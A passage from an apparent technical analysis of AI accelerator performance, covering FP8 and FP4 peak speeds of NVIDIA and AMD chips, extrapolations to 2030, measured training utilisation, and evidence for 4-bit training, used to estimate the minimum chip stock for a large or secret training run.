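Inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers, tolerates low precision better than training does, so chipmakers often advertise inference speeds in FP4. NVIDIA rates each Rubin chip at 50 petaFLOP/s for inference in NVFP4, its own version of the format, and 35 for training. Its June 2026 datasheet labels the inference figure as sparse and the training figure as dense. NVIDIA attributes the higher speed to circuits that compress data while the chip is working.

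Rubin's headline figure of 3.6 exaFLOP/s per rack is for inference on 72 packages. An analyst who divided it by 72 and used the resulting 50 petaFLOP/s in the formula would overstate the chip's FP8 peak by a factor of 2.9 and estimate a stock about a third of the right size. The FP4 training figure of 35 petaFLOP/s is a valid value of P only for a party that can train the model in FP4, which is harder than training in FP8.

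NVIDIA has also published a projection for training that resembles a minimum-stock calculation. In it, training a mixture-of-experts model with ten trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in one month takes a quarter as many Rubins as GB200 packages. Dense peak performance alone, in FP8 or FP4, would predict a ratio of 3.5 rather than 4. NVIDIA therefore seems to expect Rubin to lose a little less of its peak than Blackwell does, though this is a seller's projection and NVIDIA says that it may change. On the same page, NVIDIA claims ten times as many tokens per megawatt for inference, but using that figure to estimate how many chips a training run needs would be badly misleading.

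### Why Blackwell Ultra barely changes the estimate

A new generation can be much better for some purposes without being any faster at FP8 training. NVIDIA's comparison of Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra shows dense FP4 speed rising from 10 to 15 petaFLOP/s and memory from 192 to 288 gigabytes. NVIDIA also doubled the speed of one step in the attention calculation, which relates each token to the others, but peak FP8 speed stayed at 5 petaFLOP/s.

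At the same utilisation, a run in FP8 would need as many Blackwell Ultras as GB200 packages. Blackwell Ultra's extra memory and faster attention step might raise utilisation somewhat. Maximum power rose from 1,200 to 1,400 W, so a stock of Blackwell Ultras could draw a sixth more electricity for the same FP8 work.

NVIDIA describes Blackwell Ultra as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, comparing Blackwell Ultra's 15 petaFLOP/s in FP4 with the H100's 2 petaFLOP/s in FP8. With both chips in FP8, the ratio is 2.5. The other factor of three comes from switching from FP8 to FP4.

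NVIDIA cut other kinds of arithmetic in Blackwell Ultra to make room for more FP4. On the eight-chip boards, speed in INT8, an 8-bit format for whole numbers, fell from 72 to 3 quadrillion operations a second. Double-precision arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, fell from 296 to 10 trillion FLOP/s. The INT8 cut complicates counting in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI defines the unit by "8-bit operations", which could mean INT8 or FP8. The two speeds were equal on older chips, but using INT8 for Blackwell Ultra would rate a package at about a tenth of an H100 instead of 2.3 to 2.5.

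### AMD's thousandfold claim

AMD has promised a 1,000-fold increase in AI performance over the four years to 2027, when it plans to release the MI500. It has not said whether the claim compares packages or racks, whether both sides of the comparison use the same number format, or whether performance means raw speed or the output of a particular model.

The thousandfold figure cannot refer to the FP8 peak of a package. AMD's leading accelerator in 2023, the MI300X, had a dense FP8 peak of about 2.6 petaFLOP/s. A thousand times that is 2,600 petaFLOP/s in a single package, nearly twice the speed of a whole Helios rack with 72 MI455X chips, AMD's 2026 accelerator. Each MI455X is about eight times as fast as the MI300X.

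Much of such a number can come from changing what is compared. Going from a server with eight packages to a rack with 72 contributes a factor of nine, and going from FP8 to FP4 contributes another factor of two. Together, these changes would show an 18-fold gain even if the chips had not improved. AMD may have meant something else, such as gains from software. Without a definition, the claim gives no value for P, so the MI500's speed cells in the table stay empty.

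### Announced dates and deliveries

NVIDIA has recently delivered new chips close to the dates it announced. It presented Blackwell Ultra at GTC in March 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300*, 2025). NVIDIA and its partners were shipping systems by the Hot Chips conference later that year (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, 2025). In January 2026 NVIDIA launched Rubin, due in the second half of the year (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*). In August it said that Rubin racks were running at several cloud companies.

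Rubin's specifications changed more than its schedule did. NVIDIA raised its target for memory speed from 13 trillion bytes a second in March 2025 to 22 trillion in January 2026. In September 2026 it lowered the published figure to 19.2 trillion without an announcement, as TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) describes. Journalists noticed the change only by comparing the product page with saved copies.

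NVIDIA cut the listed FP8 speed of the eight-chip board by 7%, from 140 to 130 petaFLOP/s (17.5 to 16.25 per package), but left the rack version's unchanged. The same page still listed the old memory figures for a single Rubin, which no longer matched the totals for the board. Specifications can therefore change even after a chip starts shipping, so an estimate should include the date its author read them.

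In February 2026 SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, said that mass production of AMD's MI455X would slip to 2027. An AMD vice-president replied that the chip was "right on target" for the second half of 2026 (Killian, *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch*, 2026). In July AMD said that its Helios AI server was in full production and would ship by the end of September (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026).

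Both accounts could be right. Killian points out that SemiAnalysis had itself expected low-volume production in the second half of 2026, and that "shipments" can mean anything from test samples to large deliveries. A roadmap date usually marks the first deliveries. A party that wanted tens of thousands of packages would have to wait longer, especially if it had no large contract with the maker. NVIDIA's first Rubin shipments were due to go to eight cloud companies.

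Rubin Ultra is much less certain, because reports in 2026 cast doubt on both its rack and its design. In July SemiAnalysis said that its Kyber rack had slipped by more than a year, to 2028, because the midplane, a large circuit board inside the rack, was proving too hard to manufacture (James 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). SemiAnalysis also said that NVIDIA had cancelled its fallback, two current racks joined together, after cloud companies objected. NVIDIA denied the delay and said that its roadmap had not changed (Li 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*).

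The minimum stock depends more on the chip than on the rack. If Kyber is late, NVIDIA can still sell Rubin Ultra in its existing racks of 72, and each package will be just as fast. Utilisation during training might fall somewhat, because fewer chips would share the fastest links.

A change to the chip itself would matter far more. In June 2026 reports circulated that NVIDIA had dropped the four-die design as too complex to manufacture and would use two dies instead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* adds that NVIDIA has tested versions with 192 and 256 gigabytes of memory instead of the terabyte it had announced. NVIDIA has told the site that its "roadmap is intact", but it was responding to the Kyber report and has not commented on the number of dies.

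If a two-die Rubin Ultra kept the same speed per die, it would do about 17.5 petaFLOP/s in FP8, no more than Rubin. The minimum stock of Rubin Ultras would then be twice what the announced figure implies. The memory tests make two dies more plausible, since 256 gigabytes would be very little for a four-die package. Even a two-die chip would normally have more, though. Until NVIDIA publishes a datasheet, 35 petaFLOP/s is best treated as the upper end of a range that starts at about 17.5.

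Shortages of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside these packages, may lead to more such revisions. Tom's Hardware reports that the three main suppliers have sold all they can make through 2027, and that the head of one of them, SK Hynix, expects shortages until 2030. Cutting memory need not reduce arithmetic speed. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reports that AMD added the MI450X in November 2026, with less memory than the MI455X but the same Helios rack throughput. An FP8 estimate would therefore be the same for either chip.

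The roadmaps contain almost nothing for 2028 that the formula can use. NVIDIA plans Feynman for that year, with stacked dies and custom memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026), but it has not announced the chip's speed. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) expects the MI500 near the end of 2027 and the MI600 in 2028. AMD has described faster memory and optical links for the MI500 but has revealed no details of the MI600. Rubin is the last chip with both a datasheet and customers, so any value of P for 2028 or later has to be extrapolated from a trend.

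## Extending chip performance to 2030

Either of two published growth rates could be used to extend the roadmaps to 2030, but they give very different chip speeds. Epoch AI finds that chip performance in 16-bit formats has risen by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) finds that performance per chip in the largest AI supercomputers has risen by 60% a year, doubling about every 1.5 years. Over eight years, the first rate multiplies speed by 12 and the second by 43.

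### Two measured growth rates

The 36% rate comes from a database of more than 180 accelerators, which Epoch AI compiles mainly from manufacturers' datasheets. It includes gaming cards and small inference cards as well as the largest data-centre chips. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found the same doubling time for 32-bit arithmetic in 47 accelerators that researchers had used since 2010. It also found nearly the same growth in 1,948 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021, most of them not meant for AI.

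Pilz and colleagues instead collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, then fitted a trend to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth in performance per chip is 1.5- to 1.7-fold. However, NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100 dominated these machines in turn, so the estimate depends heavily on two changes of chip generation.

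Pilz and colleagues think their rate is higher because the largest supercomputers mostly use leading chips, while the general trend also covers average ones. Epoch AI's table suggests another reason. Its basic 16-bit series lists NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100 without their tensor cores, the circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and do most of the computation in training. That series lists the H100 at 130 trillion FLOP/s, while a separate tensor-core series lists it at 990 trillion. Between the V100 and the H100, speed grew 1.31-fold a year without tensor cores and 1.48-fold with them. But the basic series lists Blackwell chips at their tensor-core speed, so the 36% trend mixes two kinds of figure.

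### Steady growth and one-time steps

Some past gains in chip performance came from one-time changes, such as the addition of tensor cores. NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 lacked them and reached about 21 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The V100, released about 15 months later with tensor cores, reached 125 trillion, six times as much. NVIDIA's 16-bit speed grew 66% a year from the P100 to the Blackwell Ultra of 2025, but only 44% a year from the V100 onwards. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts growth in performance per chip at roughly 60% a year since 2015, a period that includes the arrival of tensor cores.

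Narrower number formats brought another large gain. The 2023 study found that, on average, tensor cores ran 8 times as fast in 16-bit formats, and 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers, as the same chip did in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At one doubling every 2.3 years, chips would have taken about seven years to achieve the first gain and eight and a half to achieve the second. Fewer bits account for only part of the speedup, because chipmakers also designed special circuits for the narrower formats.

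In the announcement of its hardware database, Epoch AI put growth in raw operations per second at only about 20% a year and attributed the rest of the 1.6-fold rate to tensor cores and narrower formats. It now sees little or no room for formats to shrink below 8 or 4 bits. A forecast that extends the full 1.6-fold rate to 2030 therefore assumes that chipmakers will find new improvements of similar size.

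### Extrapolating from the H100 and from Rubin Ultra

To extrapolate, an analyst multiplies a starting speed by the yearly growth factor once for each year. Starting from the H100's 1.979 petaFLOP/s in 2022, eight years of growth give:

- 1.979 × 1.36⁸ = 23 petaFLOP/s
- 1.979 × 1.6⁸ = 85 petaFLOP/s

The table compares both curves with NVIDIA's actual and announced chips, in petaFLOP/s of dense FP8.

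| Year | 1.36-fold a year | 1.6-fold a year | NVIDIA chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.0 | 2.0 | H100: 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.7 | 5.1 | Blackwell: 5 |
| 2026 | 6.8 | 13 | Rubin: 17.5 |
| 2027 | 9.2 | 21 | Rubin Ultra, as announced: 35 |
| 2030 | 23 | 85 | none announced |

The slower curve projects 23 petaFLOP/s for a 2030 chip. This is too low to use, because it is slower than the chip NVIDIA announced for 2027 and barely faster than AMD's MI455X of 2026. The slower rate is roughly right for 16-bit arithmetic, in which NVIDIA's chips improved 1.42-fold a year between the H100 and Rubin. In FP8 they improved 1.72-fold a year, because NVIDIA increased FP8 speed much more than 16-bit speed in Rubin. A growth rate measured in one format can therefore be badly wrong for another.

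Starting from Rubin Ultra avoids this problem, since its announced speed already includes the jump in FP8. That speed is 34.7 petaFLOP/s before rounding, and three years of growth give:

- 34.7 × 1.36³ = 87 petaFLOP/s
- 34.7 × 1.6³ = 142 petaFLOP/s

These results assume that Rubin Ultra ships as announced, which may not happen. If it has two dies instead of four and reaches only 17.5 petaFLOP/s in 2027, the same calculation gives 44 and 72. An analyst who trusts only chips with published datasheets would start from Rubin in 2026 and get 60 and 115.

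Chip performance also rises in steps as new generations arrive, which smooth growth rates hide. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. NVIDIA's FP8 peak per package did not change between 2024 and 2025. If a chip with 142 petaFLOP/s were delayed from 2030 to 2031, growth of 1.6-fold a year would imply 89 petaFLOP/s in 2030, almost the same as the lower extrapolation.

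### Three cases for 2030

Three speeds cover most of this range. The last column shows the average yearly growth since 2022 that each speed implies.

| 2030 case | FP8 dense peak (petaFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents per package | Growth after Rubin Ultra | Average growth since the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | 18 | None | 1.43-fold |
| Middle | 87 | 44 | 1.36-fold a year | 1.60-fold |
| High | 142 | 72 | 1.6-fold a year | 1.71-fold |

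The middle case almost matches the 85 petaFLOP/s that chips would reach by 2030 if performance grew 1.6-fold a year from the H100. It requires growth to slow after 2027, but only because NVIDIA's announced chips are ahead of that long-run trend. The high case requires performance to grow for eight years at the same rate as from the H100 to Rubin.

The low case assumes no progress for three years, but performance could still be lower. If the reports of a two-die Rubin Ultra are right, a chip with 35 petaFLOP/s would be an improvement on Rubin Ultra.

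NVIDIA has since given a reason to expect larger packages by 2028. That year it plans to release Rubin HPC, a scientific version of Rubin with more than 50,000 CUDA cores (general-purpose arithmetic units). Rubin has 28,672, so Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) infers that the new chip needs more dies, possibly four. At Rubin's FP8 speed per core, 50,000 cores would correspond to about 31 petaFLOP/s. NVIDIA hasn't published an FP8 figure and could give a scientific chip a different mix of circuits, but the low case looks achievable before 2030 even if Rubin Ultra disappoints.

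Pilz and colleagues' forecast is lower than the middle case. They extrapolate that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will have 2 million chips and a total 16-bit speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, or 10 petaFLOP/s per chip. Such a chip would reach 20 petaFLOP/s in FP8 if it were twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, like the H100, or about 44 if it had Rubin's ratio between the formats. Their forecast starts from xAI's Colossus in March 2025, which used H100s and H200s even though Blackwell already existed. Large systems often contain chips that are a few years old.

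A secret stock might contain even older chips. Epoch AI reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. By that measure, Rubins from 2026 would still be useful for frontier training in 2030. The three cases describe the best package a party might buy new in 2030, but a stock built up gradually would contain many slower ones.

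### What made recent chips faster

A new chip generation can gain speed from more silicon in each package, better transistors, more power or narrower number formats. These sources overlap, because extra transistors need power and narrower formats let a maker fit more arithmetic into the same silicon. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, tried to separate them before NVIDIA had published Rubin's final specifications. It predicted that Rubin would be six times as fast as the H100 at 16-bit precision, with 2.4 times as much silicon and 2.5 times the speed per unit of silicon.

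From Blackwell to Rubin, Dean expected larger dies to improve performance by a factor of 1.2, a better manufacturing process by 1.7 and other improvements by 1.1. Rubin's 16-bit speed was four times the H100's, which fell short of his forecast. Its almost ninefold gain in FP8 was more than the forecast would imply if FP8 had stayed at twice the 16-bit speed.

Transistor counts help explain this result. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on one die, and Blackwell has 208 billion on two. Rubin also has two dies, and *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a total of 336 billion. The FP8 gain from the H100 to Rubin then divides into three roughly equal factors.

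| Source of the gain, H100 to Rubin | Factor |
|---|---|
| More dies per package | 2 |
| More transistors per die | 2.1 |
| More FP8 speed per transistor | 2.1 |
| All three together | 8.8 |

Speed per transistor hardly changed in BF16. NVIDIA seems to have devoted a larger share of Rubin to low-precision arithmetic, which will be hard to repeat on the same scale. The FP8 gain is separate from any gain from switching formats, since both chips are running FP8. The three cases for 2030 exclude any further gain from training in FP4.

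Power offers another way to divide the same gain: 2.6 times the H100's maximum power, multiplied by 3.4 times the FP8 work per watt.

If NVIDIA doubles the number of dies again by 2030 and fits another 2.1 times as many transistors on each, with no further gain in FP8 speed per transistor, a package would reach 17.5 × 2 × 2.1 = 74 petaFLOP/s. This is a little below the middle case, which is therefore close to a repeat of the last four years without the one-time step. Reaching the high case of 142 petaFLOP/s would take almost another doubling, for instance from eight dies in a package or another shift of silicon towards FP8.

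### What could slow further gains

Advanced packaging, the process that joins dies and memory into one unit, may already have slowed progress. The machines that print chips can expose only a limited area at once, and the largest AI dies are close to that limit, so makers have to join more dies to add much more silicon. The reported cancellation of the four-die Rubin Ultra suggests how hard this is.

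Hardwareluxx's *Probleme beim Packaging* describes warping as the suspected cause. A very large package can bend during manufacture, and a few thousandths of a millimetre is enough to stop some of its dies from making full contact with the connections underneath. The industry is developing glass bases that might resist bending and could come into use within a few years. The German article *Nvidia Rubin Ultra* predicts that NVIDIA will not introduce a new packaging method until Feynman in 2028. That would leave time for larger packages by 2030, but little room for another delay. With two dies instead of four, the 74-petaFLOP/s package would reach only 37 petaFLOP/s, close to the low case.

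Better transistors depend on new manufacturing processes, called nodes. NVIDIA used versions of the same generation of node for the H100 and Blackwell, and a newer one for Rubin, all at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. The number of transistors per die grew by about 20% a year over this period. If transistors per die grew only 1.5-fold between 2026 and 2030 instead of 2.1-fold, the four-die package would reach about 53 petaFLOP/s. Dean expected gains in chip efficiency to get harder, although his detailed forecast ended in 2027.

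Shortages affect the number of chips more directly than their speed. Dean expected packaging and memory to limit growth in chip production to 1.65-fold a year until 2027, and a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs that dies are cut from, to limit it to about 1.25-fold a year afterwards. Epoch AI judges that high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Scarce memory can also affect chip design. The original Rubin Ultra needed 16 stacks of memory and the reported two-die version needs eight, so makers short of memory might prefer smaller packages.

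Slow growth in memory speed could also make higher peaks less useful. The 2023 study found that memory speed doubled only about every four years, although NVIDIA has recently done much better, with a 5.7-fold increase between the H100 and Rubin. If progress returned to the older rate, a package would need to do about 2,300 FP8 operations for every byte it reads to stay at its peak in the middle case and about 3,700 in the high case, compared with about 910 for Rubin.

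Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the heat they produce in 2030 will depend on how quickly their efficiency improves. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a 40% annual improvement for leading chips. Pilz and colleagues find 34% for whole supercomputers, including cooling and other equipment, and Rubin's FP8 performance per watt implies 36% a year since the H100. If efficiency improves by 34–40% a year from Rubin, which draws 1,800 W, a 2030 package would draw 2,300–2,800 W in the middle case and 3,800–4,500 W in the high case.

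NVIDIA was already planning for a similar amount of heat. *Nvidia Rubin Ultra* puts the original 144-package rack at around 600 kilowatts, or about 4,200 W per package, including each package's share of the rack's other equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (2026) says that cooling four such dies and their memory is difficult and expensive, but the plan suggests that engineers thought it was possible. If efficiency improved by only 20% a year, the middle case would need about 4,300 W per package and the high case about 7,000 W.

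## How much of the stated speed training achieves

The speeds projected for 2030 are peak speeds, and a chip delivers only part of its peak during training. A faster chip reduces the minimum stock proportionally only if that share, called utilisation, stays the same, and recent measurements suggest that utilisation often falls.

Developers usually publish model FLOPs utilisation. As *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains, it reflects training progress rather than every operation executed, so it excludes calculations that a chip repeats to save memory. Most published figures cover only the time when the job is running, so they are higher than U, which includes stoppages.

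### Where the speed is lost

The first losses occur inside the chip. Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which uses each number many times after reading it from memory. The smaller steps between these multiplications, such as rescaling a set of numbers, do only a few operations on each number, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle while data moves to and from memory. Engineers reduce this idle time by merging several steps into one, so intermediate results never leave the chip. NVIDIA reported in June 2026 that merging steps and removing the server's ordinary processor from the training loop together sped up training by more than 8% for DeepSeek-V3 and by 93% for the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B.

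Chips also lose time waiting for data from each other. Each group of chips processes different text, and after every step the groups must combine the parameter changes they have computed. When a layer is too big for one chip, the chips that share it also exchange results within the step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts the communication overhead at 10–15% with only 64 chips. It also warns that scattering a job at random across a 512-chip cluster can make it two to three times slower.

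Good software runs most communication at the same time as arithmetic, but both need the same circuits. Engineers at the AI company Reflection found that one routine for rescaling numbers occupied so much of the chip that communication stalled. Replacing it cut the time per training step by 10%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Chips also lose time waiting for one another. Developers often divide a model's layers into stages on different chips. Each batch of text passes from the first stage to the last, and the backward pass then runs from the last stage to the first. The later stages therefore sit idle at the start of a step, until work reaches them, and at the end, while the earlier stages finish the backward pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts this loss at 15–25% with four stages. If one stage has more work than the rest, all of them wait for it. NVIDIA reduced the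 imbalance between stages to below 1% for DeepSeek-V3 and gained 4% in speed. Mixture-of-experts models have the same problem when many tokens are sent to the same part of the network.

A single broken chip can stop the whole job, which then has to reload a saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since that copy was made. Reflection trained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, on 6,144 Blackwell Ultra chips for 21.9 days and had to recover 103 times. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step, and it took another 34 minutes for the chips to return to 90% of their normal speed. In 19 cases the job crashed again before reaching that speed. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model, though Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days. After fixes, the share rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

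Interruptions get more frequent as the number of chips grows. Beam's run had one recovery for about every 1,200 chip-days. At that rate, a run on 280,000 H100s would be interrupted every six minutes, which is less time than a typical recovery takes, so it would need software that can keep training without the failed chips. A run on the equivalent stock of about 32,000 Rubins would be interrupted roughly once an hour. Later chips would therefore make it easier for a secret project to keep its run going.

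Spare chips also increase the stock needed. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for its main job and kept the rest for replacements and less urgent work. A party that did the same would need 12.5% more packages than the formula gives.

### Measured utilisation in large runs

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s in BF16 and reported a utilisation of 38–43% in 2024. There were 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period. Meta also reported using about 31 million chip-hours in total. Dividing the run's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by what the chips could have done in that time at their stated speed gives 35%, the same as the reference input.

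DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 later that year on 2,048 H800s, which have the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links. It used FP8 for most of the multiplications. The company reported 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. That comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at 17% of the chips' peak FP8 speed. Each chip did about 340 trillion useful operations a second, the same as Meta's chips did in BF16. FP8 may still have helped, because a mixture-of-experts model is harder to run efficiently and DeepSeek's links were slower.

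| Run | Chips | Format | Utilisation while running | Utilisation over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Up to 16,384 H100s | BF16 | 38–43% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | Mostly FP8 | – | 17% |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 Blackwell Ultras | Mostly BF16 | 18–21% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3, as tuned by NVIDIA (2026) | Blackwell Ultras, number not stated | Mostly FP8 | 33% | – |

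Reflection reports that Beam achieved 21% of the stated speed while the job ran smoothly and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. The whole-run figure comes from the model's 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens. It means each chip averaged about 290 trillion useful operations a second, fewer than Meta got from H100s two years earlier, although the newer chip's BF16 peak is more than twice as high. Beam activates less than 5% of its parameters for each token, so its chips must move a lot of data for the arithmetic they do.

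Utilisation was lower still when Reflection continued training on longer texts, at 13.7% for 32,000 tokens and 7.7% for 512,000. Part of that drop is an artefact of how Reflection counts operations. It leaves out the attention operations that relate tokens to each other, which become more numerous as texts get longer.

Small projects can achieve a low share of the stated speed even on H100s. Training for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Turkish legal models in *Mecellem Models* (2026) reached a median of about 19–21% of peak in BF16. Estimates for Grok 4 imply 29% of the FP8 peak, but they are too rough to count as a measurement.

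### Benchmarks on Blackwell and Rubin

MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that times how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. The runs last minutes, so we can learn little from them about failures, but we can use them to compare chips on the same task. Rubin first appeared in the November 2026 round. NVIDIA (2026) reports that 1,024 Rubins trained the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark in 4.14 minutes, against 8.03 minutes for the same number of Blackwell Ultras. On the other six tests, Rubin was only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra.

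Rubin's FP8 peak is 3.5 times Blackwell Ultra's, so if both chips used FP8, a doubling of delivered speed means that utilisation fell by over 40%. In June, NVIDIA had reached 1,648 trillion useful operations a second per Blackwell Ultra on DeepSeek-V3, or 33% of the FP8 peak. If the Blackwell Ultras in the November test ran at about that speed, each Rubin reached 18% of its peak. CoreWeave, a cloud company, measured a speedup of 2.7 times, but it compared Rubin with the older GB200.

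Software for a new chip usually improves. NVIDIA's June figure for Blackwell Ultra was 27% higher than three months earlier on the same hardware. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* attributes gains of 20–85% on NVIDIA's chips in the November round to software tuning, and about 20% on AMD's. Rubin's 18% will therefore probably rise.

Chips with the same peak can also train at different speeds. Blackwell Ultra has the same FP8 peak as the GB200, but NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that it trained up to 1.6 times as fast. NVIDIA attributes the gain mainly to more memory and power. With more memory, each chip can hold more of the model and spend less time exchanging data. The formula treats the two chips as equal, so it may overstate the number of Blackwell Ultras a run needs by a third or more.

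Adding chips to the same task brings diminishing returns:

| System and benchmark | Increase in chips | Share of the ideal speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin, DeepSeek-V3 | 256 to 1,024 | Over 97% |
| Blackwell, Llama 3.1 405B | 512 to 5,120 | 85% |
| Google's Ironwood, DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 to 8,192 | 74% |
| Blackwell Ultra, DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 to 10,240 | 58% |

NVIDIA published the first figure in its November post and the second after an earlier round. The last two are calculated from the times listed in IT之家's article on the November results, *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*. Google claims 96% efficiency up to 4,096 chips, so most of its efficiency loss came in the final doubling. These figures exaggerate what a real run would lose. Ten thousand chips finished the DeepSeek-V3 test in 83 seconds, so each had very little work to do between exchanges of data, while a frontier run has far more work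 to divide.

### How 8-bit and 4-bit training work

In the FP4 format on NVIDIA's chips, a 4-bit number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. The numbers inside a model are often far smaller than 0.5, so rounding them directly to these values would turn nearly all of them into zero.

The solution is to give each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.012. The chip stores a factor of 0.002 for the block and divides every number by it, so 0.012 becomes 6, the largest value the format can hold. Another number, 0.0064, becomes 3.2 and rounds to 3, which stands for 0.006. After multiplying two blocks, the chip applies their factors to restore the original scale and adds the results in a wider format.

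FP8 works similarly but can represent many more values, so the blocks can be larger. DeepSeek used blocks of 128 by 128 for the model's parameters. NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, uses blocks of 16 numbers, with an 8-bit scaling factor for each block and another factor for the whole matrix. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as factors, so it often wastes part of its small range.

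NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) found that, even with scaling, training failed when all the linear layers, which do most of the multiplication, used FP4. The researchers therefore kept about 16% of these layers in BF16, most of them at the end of the network. They also kept attention in a wider format and the master copy of the parameters in 32 bits.

The training method also used three other techniques. One mixes the numbers in a block before rounding, so that a single very large number doesn't force the rest towards zero. Another gives the parameters the same rounded values in the forward and backward passes. The third rounds each number up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so that 3.2 becomes 3 four times out of five and 4 otherwise. This keeps the average correct, so small errors don't build up in one direction over millions of steps.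 Removing any of these techniques made the 12-billion-parameter test model learn worse.

### The evidence for 4-bit training

Researchers judge a number format mainly by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. NVIDIA trained its 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run, and the gap widened to slightly over 1.5% at the end. On a hard general-knowledge test, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model scored 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did worse on coding, at 56.7% against 59.5%, though NVIDIA thinks this difference could be noise.

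Later work has narrowed the gap. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared methods on two models and improved on NVIDIA's original method. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) tested several 4-bit methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. The largest test is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active.

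| Study | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the baseline | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Slightly over 1.5% at the end | FP8 |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 1.5% | BF16 |
| *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% | BF16 |
| *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% | BF16 |
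| Hu | 8 billion | Up to 160 billion | 0.87–2.11% | BF16 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average | Short BF16 continuations |

Nemotron 3 Ultra's result is the most relevant to a frontier run, but its baseline is the weakest. NVIDIA took saved copies of the model from three points in training, continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses, rather than training a second copy in BF16 from the start. This could miss damage that builds up slowly and that a short continuation can't repair. The run also became unstable late in training. Switching to BF16 didn't fix the instability, so FP4 probably wasn't sustaining it, although the test can't rule out that FP4 helped start it.

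Many other studies are much smaller. *TetraJet-v2* (2025) tested models with 70 to 370 million parameters on up to 212 billion tokens. In *MixFP4* (2026), NVIDIA's original method was unstable on a model with 114 million parameters, which suggests that the method doesn't automatically work with other designs.

Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1/75 of the published target and less than 1/700 of the extrapolated one. There is no public evidence that FP4 works at the scale of either target. Reinforcement learning in FP4 is also largely untested. NVIDIA's 2025 study left post-training to future work, and Reflection used BF16, with 32-bit precision in places.

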